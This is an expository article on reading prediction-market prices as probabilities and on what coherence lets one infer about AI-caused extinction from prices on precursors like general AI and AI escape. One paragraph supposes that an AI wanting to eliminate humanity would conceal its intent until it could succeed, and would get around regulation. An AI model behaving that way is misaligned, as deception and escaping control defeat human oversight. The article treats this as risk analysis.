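# What prices on AI milestones and incidents can say about the probability of extinction

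## Contracts, probabilities and coherence

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders and journalists commonly read a contract's price as the probability of the event. Prediction markets and similar forecasting websites carry many questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern capability milestones, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Others concern incidents in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its developer's control.

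Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but no market supplies a usable price for that. Markets do supply prices for precursors, which are events that may come before extinction, and people might try to calculate the risk from those prices. Probability theory determines exactly how much the prices can constrain the probability of extinction. The answer depends on what a price is and what makes a set of probabilities consistent.

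### The yes/no contract

The basic instrument is a contract that pays $1 if the answer to a question turns out to be yes and nothing if it turns out to be no. *Working with Event Contracts*, a guide by the US exchange Kalshi, explains that contracts are always created in pairs, when the exchange matches two users who want opposite sides of the same question. For example, one user pays 60 cents for the Yes contract and the other pays 40 cents for the No contract. When the question has an answer, the user who was right receives the whole dollar. Neither can lose more than they paid. The prices come from the orders users place, not from the exchange.

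The argument for reading a price of 60 cents as a probability of 0.60 starts from traders' expected profits. Suppose a trader believes the probability of Yes is 0.70. If she buys Yes at 60 cents, she gains 40 cents with probability 0.70 and loses 60 cents with probability 0.30, so her expected profit is 0.70 × 0.40 − 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.10, or ten cents a contract. A trader who puts the probability at 0.50 expects the same profit from buying No. Only someone whose probability is exactly 0.60 expects no profit from either side. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so it settles somewhere within the range of the traders' beliefs.

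The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that nobody had shown where among those beliefs the price would settle. In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, built a small model. Each trader has wealth $y$ and believes that the event has probability $q$; the contract trades at price $\pi$. If traders have logarithmic utility (a standard assumption on which an extra dollar matters less to a person the richer that person is), the number of contracts each one buys is

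$$x = \frac{y\,(q-\pi)}{\pi\,(1-\pi)},$$

where a negative number means selling. Every contract that one trader buys another must sell, so all the $x$'s together have to sum to zero. When wealth has no connection with belief, that happens at one price only, the average of the traders' beliefs.

Three traders might each have $100 and put the probability of an event at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. At a price of 0.60, the trader at 0.70 wants to buy about 42 contracts, the trader at 0.50 wants to sell about 42, and the trader at 0.60 stays out, so the market clears at the mean of their beliefs. If the trader at 0.70 has $300 instead, her belief gets three times the weight and the price rises to 0.64, the wealth-weighted mean.

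Under other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk, the price does not exactly equal their mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the gap was typically within a percentage point when beliefs were moderately spread out, and that it was widest for prices close to $0 or $1. It is therefore reasonable to read the price as a probability, but that probability approximates the average opinion of the traders, who may be wrong. Fees, thin trading and long waits for payment also pull actual quotes away from that average.

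### Markets, platforms and panels

Several kinds of organisation publish numbers that look like market prices. Kalshi and Polymarket run real-money markets. Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *Trump administration proposes new rules on prediction markets*, that US law treats their listings as "event contracts", a financial product closer to soybean futures than to a bet with a bookmaker, and that a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees them. Sports account for a large majority of the trading. On Polymarket, when two traders' offers add up to a dollar, they pay in that dollar and one receives a Yes token and the other a No token. Kalshi uses the same pairing. Polymarket's documentation explains the resulting prices under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities".

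Manifold runs markets in a play-money currency called mana. Each share pays one mana if it turns out correct, so 300 Yes shares return either 300 mana or nothing. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana and does not let anyone convert mana to cash. Traders compete for standing among other users. Anyone can open a market on any question, and the person who opens it normally decides how it resolves. This is one reason Manifold has questions that no regulated exchange would list.

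Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site "is not a prediction market", since its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. Instead, they enter probabilities. Metaculus publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Forecasters can earn leaderboard positions, medals and some cash prizes in tournaments. One of the site's most cited questions is when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

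Expert panels also do away with open entry. The organisers choose participants for their knowledge of a field or their forecasting record, ask them a fixed list of questions, and usually report the median answer.

Only the real-money and play-money markets have prices in the strict sense, meaning a sum at which one person will buy and another will sell. A Metaculus median or a panel median summarizes stated opinions. This difference affects how far to trust a number and what sort of error to expect in it, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of consistency, which needs only a number that somebody is prepared to treat as a probability.

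### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Suppose a commuter gives rain tomorrow morning a probability of 0.40 and a late train a probability of 0.25. These are marginal probabilities, because each is the probability of one event whether or not the other happens. She also gives a probability of 0.20 to both happening, which is a joint probability.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. To find it, one divides the joint probability by the marginal probability of the event taken as given:

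$$P(\text{late} \mid \text{rain}) = \frac{P(\text{rain and late})}{P(\text{rain})} = \frac{0.20}{0.40} = 0.50.$$

So if she wakes to rain, she should put the chance of a late train at one half. This differs from the probability of rain given a late train, which is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

Rearranging the formula gives the joint probability as a product, 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. A common mistake is to multiply the two marginals instead, which gives 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, half the commuter's figure. Multiplying marginals is correct only for independent events, where learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, and rain and late trains are not independent here.

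A marginal price is the price of a contract on a single event, read as that event's probability. Most published numbers are marginal prices. One exception is Metaculus's "conditional pairs", in which forecasters give one probability for an event if a second event happens and another if it does not. The site later cancels the forecast whose condition was not met. A conditional probability that connects one event to the next in this way is a conditional link.

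### Coherence

The commuter's numbers fit together, but not every set of numbers does. The usual way to check is a betting test. It assumes that a person who gives an event a probability of 0.30 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a $1 contract on it, and would be willing to buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that she regards as individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the word *coherent* in 1937 for probabilities that don't allow a Dutch book.

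The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. A bookmaker sells her two contracts for a total of $1.02, one paying $1 if the statement is true and the other paying $1 if it is false. Exactly one will pay, so she is certain to lose two cents.

Probabilities of several events can fail the test in less obvious ways. Suppose the commuter keeps her probability of a late train at 0.25 but, after a week of storms, raises her probability of "rain and a late train" to 0.30. A bookmaker sells her a contract on the combination for 30 cents and buys one on the late train alone from her for 25 cents, which leaves her 5 cents down before the morning begins.

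| What happens | Her contract on "rain and late" pays her | Her contract on "late" costs her | Her total, with the 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, train late | $1 | $1 | −$0.05 |
| No rain, train late | $0 | $1 | −$1.05 |
| Train on time | $0 | $0 | −$0.05 |

She loses in every row because she gave a combination of events a higher probability than one of the events in it, and no weather forecast can correct that error.

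Both examples rest on three rules, the axioms of probability. No probability is negative; an event that is certain has probability 1; and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. By the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose betting odds break these rules is open to a sure loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that odds which obey the rules are safe from a sure loss on any finite number of bets. Because of the converse, we can show that some probability of extinction is compatible with a given set of prices by writing down one complete assignment of probabilities that includes both that probability and the prices and obeys the three rules.

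Philosophers disagree about how much the betting argument establishes. A person with incoherent probabilities can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same incoherent odds that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if the bets are reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the loss is sure only if somebody places the bets and somebody settles them. A bet on human extinction could not really be settled. These are objections to the claim that rationality requires everyone's degrees of belief to obey the axioms. They matter much less when someone has already agreed to treat a list of prices as probabilities. That person has already accepted the three rules, and an imagined bet is a convenient way to check whether a further number breaks them.

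On a working exchange, a trader who notices incoherent prices can make a sure profit from them, and those trades push the prices back into line, at least to within the cost of trading. Metaculus has no such correction. It computes a separate median for each question in a group and does not force the medians to add up to 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can occur.

### The missing price

Anyone who buys Yes on human extinction and is right will not be alive to collect. Nobody therefore has a financial reason to buy at any price, and an exchange that listed the contract would learn little from it. Manifold has a play-money market on whether no human will be alive on 1 January 2030, but its price is a poor guide to the risk for the same reason, as users say in the comments.

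That leaves prices on precursors and none on extinction itself. A result proved by de Finetti, and restated by Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, describes which probabilities of extinction remain coherent once a person has accepted the precursor prices. Given the probabilities of finitely many events, the probability of one further event is either fixed or free to take any value in an interval, including the end points. For example, a price for rain fixes the probability of no rain. In most other cases there is an interval, and it can run from 0 to 1, in which case the prices do not constrain the further event's probability at all.

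Even when the probabilities of two events are known exactly, they can leave the probability of one given the other completely unconstrained. An example that Caprio and Seidenfeld use for a related purpose shows this. Two coin tosses each have a probability of 0.50 of landing heads, but the tosses may influence each other in some unknown way. The probability of two heads can then be anything from 0, if the second coin always lands opposite to the first, to 0.50, if it always copies the first. The probability that the second coin lands heads given that the first one did can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

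For AI, an invented example will serve throughout. It involves three events:

- **A**: someone builds a general AI system by 2035. A contract on A trades at $0.60.
- **B**: an AI system escapes its developer's control for a month, by 2035. A contract on B trades at $0.30.
- **X**: AI causes human extinction by 2035. No contract on X exists.

Both prices are made up, and round for ease of calculation. A and B are the precursors. Neither implies the other, since a system well short of general ability might escape, and a general system might not. The example includes no market price for A and B together, for either one conditional on the other, or for X conditional on both. One person might propose a probability of 0.001 for X, another 0.05 and a third 0.50. The task is to find out which of these figures can be combined with 0.60 and 0.30 without allowing a sure loss, and what further assumptions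 would rule some of them out.

Every result of this kind has the same form: if you accept these prices as your probabilities, then your probability of X must lie between certain limits. Coherent probabilities can still be very wrong about the world. A trader who gives A a probability of 0.60 and one who gives it 0.06 can both be coherent. Nobody has to adopt a market's price as their own probability. Someone who thinks B deserves 0.10 can replace 0.30 with that number and repeat the calculation to find the limits that apply to her.

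## What one precursor price implies

In the simplest version of the problem there is a single price. Suppose the only contract available is the one on A, general AI by 2035, at $0.60. If AI causes human extinction by 2035, it does so either in a world where someone has built a general system or in a world where nobody has. The probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of those two possibilities. Writing M for any precursor,

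$$P(X) = P(X \mid M)\,P(M) + P(X \mid \text{not } M)\,\bigl(1 - P(M)\bigr).$$

This is the law of total probability. A market in M gives P(M), and therefore 1 − P(M), but neither of the conditional probabilities.

For A the equation becomes P(X) = 0.60 × P(X | A) + 0.40 × P(X | not A). Someone who wants P(X) to be 0.05 can set both conditionals to 0.05. This assigns 0.03 to A with extinction, 0.57 to A without it, 0.02 to extinction without A, and 0.38 to neither. These numbers add up to 1 and agree with the price, so no bookmaker can exploit them. The same method works for any value from 0 to 1, so the price of A alone does not constrain P(X). Setting the conditionals equal means treating general AI as irrelevant to extinction, which few people believe, but setting P(X | A) to 0.08 and P(X | not A) to 0.005 also gives 0.05.

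The equation does restrict people who supply one of the missing numbers themselves. Its second term cannot be negative, so P(X) must be at least P(X | M) × P(M). McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this as a check on their respondents. They asked AI experts and skilled forecasters for three numbers: the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, the probability of some earlier warning sign, and the probability of extinction given that sign. If the first number was too small for the other two, the survey asked the respondent to revise. (The check required P(X) to be strictly larger than the product. Equality is coherent too, when extinction has no chance of happening without the sign.)

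The inequality can be rearranged as P(X | M) ≤ P(X) / P(M). Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.05 and accepts 0.60 for A cannot put the probability of extinction given A above about 0.083. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who puts extinction at one in a million. He must therefore believe that he has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

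### Necessary and sufficient precursors

The price of A begins to constrain P(X) once somebody adds a logical relation between the two events. Suppose M is a necessary precursor, an event without which the kind of extinction in question cannot happen. Then P(X | not M) is 0, the second term disappears, and

$$P(X) = P(X \mid M)\,P(M) \le P(M),$$

because no conditional probability exceeds 1. If AI cannot cause extinction by 2035 unless someone has built a general system by then, P(X) is at most 0.60. As P(X | A) runs from 0 to 1, P(X) takes every value from 0 to 0.60, so the price gives no tighter bound than that.

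A sufficient precursor is an event after which extinction by the deadline is certain. In that case P(X | M) is 1, and

$$P(X) = P(M) + P(X \mid \text{not } M)\,\bigl(1 - P(M)\bigr) \ge P(M).$$

If general AI by 2035 guaranteed extinction by 2035, anyone who accepted the price would have to give extinction at least 0.60.

| What is assumed about A, priced at $0.60 | Possible values of P(X) |
|---|---|
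| Nothing | 0 to 1 |
| A is necessary for X | 0 to 0.60 |
| A is sufficient for X | 0.60 to 1 |
| A is both | exactly 0.60 |

Many contracts about AI risk belong in the first row. For example, Kalshi (2024) notified its regulator of a contract on whether anyone would mention existential AI risk at a White House briefing before a given date. Such a mention and human extinction can each happen without the other, so the price puts no limit on P(X), though it might be decent evidence about the politics of AI.

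A guaranteed lower bound above zero would need a sufficient precursor, an event that makes extinction certain, and no market prices one. General AI might be safe. People might shut down an escaped system, or it might do little harm. Even a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about seven billion people alive. The best candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An article in Scientific American reports that some people think a superintelligence would be nearly certain to wipe humanity out. The article itself started from the opposite hypothesis, that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for AI to kill them all. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a survey of questions on Manifold and Metaculus, cites a Manifold market that put extinction at 32% if superintelligence arrives by 2030, which is high but still far below 100%.

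The only events that do guarantee extinction are restatements of it, such as "no human is alive on 1 January 2036", and a contract on one of those cannot pay its winners. So every usable price is compatible with P(X) = 0. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters in a large tournament had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. They may be badly overconfident, but showing that they are wrong requires an argument about what happens after the precursor, not just the precursor's price.

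### The wording and the deadline

The upper bound depends on M being necessary, and M is the event described in the contract's written rules, which can be much narrower than the title. For example, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, which people can trade through a cryptocurrency wallet app, pays if a company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The rules exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI".

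Extinction could happen without a company ever announcing that it has built general AI. The company might keep its system secret or call it something else, a government might build the system instead, or the system might kill everyone before anybody announces it. The announcement is therefore not a necessary precursor, and the contract's price gives no upper bound on the probability of extinction, even if extinction requires general AI. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* has a milder form of the same problem. Its rules use the date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report describes the system's capabilities, so a general system that nobody had described in public would not count.

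The invented contract on A avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether someone *builds* a general system. But A still may not be necessary for extinction, since a specialised system that was superb at designing pathogens and poor at everything else might be enough to cause it. The case that B is necessary is weaker still. B requires an AI system to escape its developer's control for a month, but an escaped system might need only a week, and a system that kills on its owner's orders never has to escape. Anyone who uses the bound therefore has to judge whether A or B is necessary, based on how they think AI could cause extinction.

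She can also allow for some doubt. If she thinks the probability of extinction *without* general AI is at most 0.02, then P(X) is at most 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62. In general,

$$P(X) \le P(M) + P(X \text{ and not } M).$$

A contract's wording may leave a small chance that extinction happens without the precursor counting as having occurred, and the bound has to allow for that chance. An allowance of 0.02, which no market prices, raises a bound of 0.60 only to 0.62, but it triples the bound when the precursor trades at $0.01, from 0.01 to 0.03.

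A precursor's price can cap the probability of extinction only up to the contract's deadline. In April 2026 the contracts in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* stood at 15% for an announcement by OpenAI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If such an announcement were necessary for extinction, contrary to the last few paragraphs, each price would cap the probability of extinction before the same date. The prices would put no cap on extinction by 2040, because OpenAI could make its announcement in 2033 and extinction could follow in 2038, after all three contracts had settled as No.

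The bound therefore holds only if the contract runs at least as long as the period in which extinction might occur. If general AI is necessary for extinction, a contract on general AI by 2045 also bounds the probability of extinction by 2035. But if prices are coherent, it cannot be cheaper than the 2035 contract, so it never gives a tighter bound. The fewest people want to trade long-dated contracts, which makes it awkward to bound a risk that many people discuss over the whole century.

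### Nested disasters

If a precursor is defined by a death toll, we can tell that it is necessary for extinction without a theory of AI. If everyone dies, then at least 1,000 people have died, as have at least a million people and at least a tenth of humanity. These events are nested, meaning that each implies the milder ones.

The definitions still have to match, and on real platforms they often don't. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a pair of Metaculus questions that count only disasters in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly, and exclude those that a person ordered or negligently allowed. A Manifold question on a million deaths also counts deliberate misuse. If X includes the case where a government tells an AI system to spread a plague and the plague kills everyone, only the Manifold question can bound X. *The curve of AI death*, a post by someone who opened a series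 of such markets on Manifold, leaves open a reader's question about whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen.

Suppose three contracts share a deadline of 2035 and a definition of "caused by AI" as broad as the one in X. Their invented prices are $0.40 for at least 1,000 deaths, $0.05 for at least a million, and $0.01 for at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Each price is an upper bound on P(X), and the tightest is 0.01. The table splits the future into separate outcomes, with $x$ as the probability of extinction.

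| Deaths caused by AI by 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 to a million | 0.35 |
| A million to a tenth of humanity | 0.04 |
| A tenth of humanity or more, with survivors | 0.01 − x |
| Everyone | x |

The column adds up to 1 for any $x$, and no entry is negative as long as $x$ is between 0 and 0.01. Only the price of the most severe contract limits the probability of extinction, because the two milder prices appear only in the top three rows. If the price for 1,000 deaths rose from \$0.40 to \$0.90, the first row would fall to 0.10 and the second would rise to 0.85, but the limits on $x$ would not change.

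If the price for a tenth of humanity doesn't move after a jump like that, the traders have collectively judged that the news concerns smaller disasters. Many people would still find the news alarming and raise their estimate of extinction. They might be right to, but they would be disagreeing with the third price.

Contracts on milder disasters can help check whether prices are consistent. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found a Manifold series that put at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and at least 1,000 deaths at 55%. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the first price should not be higher than the second, and a trader could profit from the difference without risk. The thinly traded markets in the series each had fewer than 15 traders. Until someone corrects such a pair, nobody can calculate a coherent probability of extinction from it.

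### Extending the curve to everyone

Many people feel that the milder prices ought to be worth more than this. The economist Tim Harford, in a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, discussed a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters of increasing size, from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. One advantage, he suggested, is that people can observe the smaller losses, which might tell us something about the larger risks. To turn that into a number for extinction, one needs a rule that connects small disasters to large ones, and the usual candidate is a power law:

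$$P(\text{at least } n \text{ deaths}) = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Two prices are enough to fix the constants $C$ and $\alpha$. Each time the death toll grows tenfold, the probability shrinks by a constant factor. In the invented example, the price falls from 0.40 for 1,000 deaths to 0.05 for a million, a factor of eight over three tenfold steps. Each step therefore halves the probability, and $\alpha$ is about 0.30. Going from a million deaths to eight billion takes another 3.9 steps. Halving 0.05 that many times gives about 0.0033, so the probability of extinction on this curve is roughly one in 300.

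Any probability of extinction from 0 to 0.01 is coherent with the three prices, so the extra precision of a single estimate comes entirely from the curve. That curve gives 0.0067 for the death of a tenth of humanity, but the contract trades at 0.01, so someone might prefer to draw the line through the two most severe prices instead. That line gives a probability of extinction of 0.0057.

A power law also has no upper limit. The first curve gives "at least 80 billion deaths" half the probability of "at least eight billion", although there are not 80 billion people. The calculation above counts all the probability beyond eight billion deaths as extinction. If we instead cut the curve off at the world's population and spread that probability over smaller disasters, almost none is left for the outcome in which everyone dies. The choice between these two treatments affects the estimate more than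 the prices do, and the prices give no reason to prefer either.

There is still a reasonable case for the method. *The curve of AI death* argues that forecasters should start by assuming a power law for AI deaths, because plagues, wars and financial disasters all roughly follow one. People who expect AI to go from a few deaths straight to eight billion are claiming an exception, and the post argues that their thought experiments are too weak to justify one, though it allows that AI's curve may be "spikier" than usual. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* offers a way to judge whether AI belongs with those other disasters. It argues that most technologies have never caused a catastrophe, so forecasters should look for technologies that share properties with what has caused them, such as self-replicating organisms and organised groups of people seeking resources, land or power. An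 AI system that copied itself and gathered resources would resemble both. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) had already extended a power law to the whole human population by listing, among possible yardsticks for AI, the chance that bioterrorism and biological warfare kill eight billion people if their death tolls follow one.

Past disasters are a weak basis for estimating the probability of AI-caused extinction. No class of past events resembles it closely enough to supply a rate, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues. A curve can also fit well in one range and badly in another. The historical catastrophes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* roughly follow a power law where the death rate was above 1%, but depart from it below that. The contracts that attract traders mostly concern disasters that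 would kill far less than 1% of humanity, which is the range where the power law fits badly.

A more specific objection is that the severity of AI incidents might jump from small accidents to extinction. Unlike a plague, an AI system that wanted to remove humanity, and understood that people would shut it down after a failed attempt, would have a reason to do nothing visible until it expected to succeed. The record would then show scattered accidents and very little of intermediate severity before a possible extinction. Safety rules could have a similar effect. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* predicts that severity will rise gradually as things stand, but says that strict regulation might prevent notable incidents until some system was capable enough to get around it, and that such a system could probably cause a very large disaster.

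Some departures from the curve make extinction less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and skilled forecasters, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some respondents expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the probability falls faster than a power law for the largest disasters, and a high price on small disasters might even be mildly reassuring about large ones.

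These views disagree about the last link, the probability of extinction given that all the priced precursors have happened. In the invented example, this is the probability that everyone dies if at least a tenth of humanity does. The first curve sets it at one half, because going from a tenth to everyone is one tenfold step. Someone who expects a jump would put it close to 1, which raises P(X) towards 0.01, while someone who thinks some people would always survive would put it close to 0. Metaculus has asked a similar question, whether an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population would go on to kill 95% or more. The median answer in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* was 50%, almost exactly what the invented curve implies, but a quarter of the forecasters said 15% or less and another quarter 87.5% or more.

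## What several precursor prices imply together

Among nested disasters, only the price of the most severe one limits the probability of extinction. Most precursors are not nested, and neither are the two in the invented example, general AI (A, priced at 0.60) and a month-long escape (B, priced at 0.30). Their prices don't determine how likely both events are to happen, which matters to anyone who thinks extinction requires both or that either could lead to it.

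### All of them, or at least one

A and B can both happen only if B happens, so the joint probability cannot exceed 0.30. It also has a lower limit, which is easier to see with higher prices. If two events trade at 0.90 and 0.80, their probabilities of not happening are 0.10 and 0.20. The probability that at least one doesn't happen is at most the sum, 0.30, so the probability that both happen is at least 0.70. For A and B, the probabilities of not happening are 0.40 and 0.70, which add up to more than 1. A and B could therefore be mutually exclusive, so the lower limit is 0.

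The same reasoning works for any number of events. If there are $n$ of them with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, at least one fails with a probability of at most $n - \sum p_i$. Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower limit in

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum p_i-(n-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all happen})\ \le\ \min p_i.$$

The probability that at least one event happens has limits of its own. It cannot be lower than the probability of the likeliest event, and it cannot be higher than the sum of all the probabilities, or than 1:

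$$\max p_i\ \le\ P(\text{at least one happens})\ \le\ \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum p_i\Bigr).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. George Boole gave limits of this kind in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. In the invented example, the probability that both A and B happen is between 0 and 0.30, and the probability that at least one happens is between 0.60 and 0.90.

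### Events as stretches of a line

Nobody can tighten these limits without further information. We can draw the possible futures as points on a line of length 1, where the length of a stretch is its probability. A is then a stretch of length 0.60 and B a stretch of length 0.30. The prices fix these lengths but not where the stretches lie, so they don't determine how much A and B overlap.

Suppose A runs from 0 to 0.60. If B runs from 0 to 0.30, it lies inside A, so the overlap is 0.30 and the two events together cover 0.60 of the line. If B runs from 0.60 to 0.90, they don't overlap and together cover 0.90. Sliding B from the first position to the second produces every overlap between 0.30 and 0. Each position is a complete assignment of probabilities that matches both prices, so every value in the interval is coherent.

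With more than two events, starting every stretch at the left-hand end of the line gives the highest probability that they all happen and the lowest probability that at least one does. Laying the failures end to end gives the lowest probability that all the events happen. For example, if five events are each priced at 0.9, each failure has length 0.1, so together the failures cover half the line and all five events happen on the other half. If the failures are too long to fit, they continue from the left-hand end and cover the whole line, so the lowest probability is zero. Laying the events themselves end to end in the same way gives the highest probability that at least one happens.

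Gilio and Sanfilippo (2021), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, proved that the limits are attainable for any number of logically independent events. Events are logically independent if every combination of their happening and not happening is possible, whatever its probability. Rain and a late train are logically independent, although one makes the other likelier. Nested disasters are not logically independent, because a disaster that kills a million people also kills 1,000. For the invented contracts on 1,000 deaths (0.40) and a million deaths (0.05), the Fréchet bounds allow a joint probability between 0 and 0.05, but the nesting makes it exactly 0.05.

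The lower limits for different combinations of events cannot always hold at the same time. If three events each have a probability of 0.5, any two of them might never happen together. But this cannot be true of all three pairs at once, because the probabilities of the three events would then add up to 1.5. Gilio and Sanfilippo showed that for three logically independent events, it is always coherent to set every joint probability at its upper limit, or to set every one at the product of the separate probabilities. Setting every one at its lower limit is sometimes incoherent. Someone who takes the most reassuring figure for each pair of precursors may therefore end up with incoherent figures that a bookmaker could easily exploit.

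### How wide the interval is

For two events with probabilities $p$ and $q$, subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives a width of

$$\min(p,\ q,\ 1-p,\ 1-q).$$

The width of the interval for the joint probability is the smallest distance between either price and 0 or 1. For A and B it is 0.30. The interval for "at least one" has the same width, because that probability equals $p + q$ minus the joint probability. The interval is widest when both events are priced at 0.50, since the joint probability can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.50. If both are priced at 0.99, it only runs from 0.98 to 0.99.

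The interval usually gets wider with more events. The table shows five events that all trade at the same price, with the figures that would follow if they were independent.

| Price of each event | All five happen | All five, if independent | At least one happens | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 to 1 | above 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 to 1 | above 0.999 |
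| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.97 |

Five events can each be priced at 0.8 even if there is no chance that all five happen. The lower limit on the probability that all $n$ events happen is above 0 only when their average price is more than $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.80 for five events and 0.90 for ten. Each added event lowers this limit by the probability that the event doesn't happen, until the limit reaches 0. For milestones priced at 0.95, the lower limit is 0.50 with ten milestones and 0 with twenty. The upper limit on the joint probability falls only when the new contract is cheaper than all the others.

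### From the milestones to extinction

Suppose the five contracts at 0.9 cover the successive steps in someone's account of how AI could kill everyone. If we accept the prices as probabilities, the probability that all five steps happen is at least 0.5. This lower bound applies to extinction only if the five steps together suffice for it. Otherwise, the prices imply no lower bound above zero on the probability of extinction.

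If the precursors could all happen without extinction following, the probability of extinction is at least their joint probability multiplied by the probability of extinction given that they all happen, just as with a single precursor. Suppose the joint probability of five precursors is at least 0.50. If a forecaster sets the conditional probability at 0.10, the probability of extinction is at least 0.05. If she sets it at 0, the five prices imply no minimum above zero. Adding milestones helps only if it makes extinction more likely given that everything on the list happens, and even then each addition lowers the joint probability or leaves it unchanged.

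The upper limits need a different assumption, that the milestones are necessary precursors. If extinction by AI requires both A and B, its probability is at most 0.30, the lower of the two prices. If it requires at least one of them, the limit is 0.90, the sum of the prices. This is looser than the 0.60 limit that applies when A alone is necessary, because it also allows for extinction through B without A. Each further route that someone considers possible adds another price to the sum, and once the sum reaches 1, it no longer limits the probability.

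### Independence and weaker assumptions

Many people avoid the wide interval by multiplying the prices. For A and B this gives 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is correct only if the two events are independent. Independence is doubtful, because rapid progress in AI would make both events more likely, and a general system would probably be better at escaping than a narrow one. B could also make A less likely, if an escaped system frightened governments into halting development.

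We can say something about the direction of the dependence without claiming to know its strength. The table gives the results for A and B.

| What is assumed about A (0.60) and B (0.30) | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| They are independent | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Neither makes the other less likely | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Neither makes the other more likely | 0 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
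| B cannot happen without A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| They cannot both happen | 0 | 0.90 |

If A and B are both necessary for extinction, their highest possible joint probability is the cap on P(X). Many people would find it most natural to assume that the events tend to go together, which leaves the cap at 0.30. Assuming independence lowers it to the product, 0.18. Anyone who uses the product as a cap is therefore relying on the claim that the events do not occur together more often than chance would produce, which is the part of independence that is hardest to believe.

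Assuming independence also gives an answer near one end of the possible range, at least for rare events. If two disasters are priced at 0.01 each, the probability that both happen is between 0 and 0.01, and independence puts it at 0.0001. The probability that at least one happens is between 0.01 and 0.02, and independence puts it at 0.0199. So multiplying the small probabilities of several necessary steps gives nearly the lowest answer that the prices allow, while using independence to combine a list of unlikely disasters gives nearly the highest.

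When traders disagree, multiplying the prices of events A and B can also misstate the average probability they give to both happening, even if each trader thinks the events are independent. Suppose half the money in a market belongs to people who expect fast progress and give A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.50. The other half belongs to sceptics who give 0.30 and 0.10. In the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, where a price is the wealth-weighted mean of beliefs, A trades at 0.60 and B at 0.30. The product of those prices is 0.18. But the first group gives both events happening a probability of 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the sceptics give it 0.03, so a contract on both would trade at 0.24.

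Knowing the joint probability of each pair of events is not always enough to determine the probability that all of them happen, either. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the three events are that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two coins match. Each event has a probability of 0.50 and each pair has a joint probability of 0.25, as independence requires. All three happen whenever both coins land heads, which has a probability of 0.25. If the third event is instead that the coins *differ*, the prices on individual events and pairs stay the same, but all three can never happen together. Full independence would give all three a joint probability of 0.125 in both cases.

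### A multiplication on a forum

A commenter on a forum wanted to show that people who put the near-term probability of extinction at 50% or more were overconfident. He broke the risk into four factors and gave each a maximum probability. The factors were that superintelligence arrives by 2035 on the current trajectory (0.75), that no major disruption to AI development happens before then (0.80), that nobody has worked out how to align or control such a system by then (0.90), and that an unaligned superintelligence leaves nobody alive (0.90). Their product was 0.486, just under 50%. Someone replied that the commenter could not multiply the first two factors because they were correlated.

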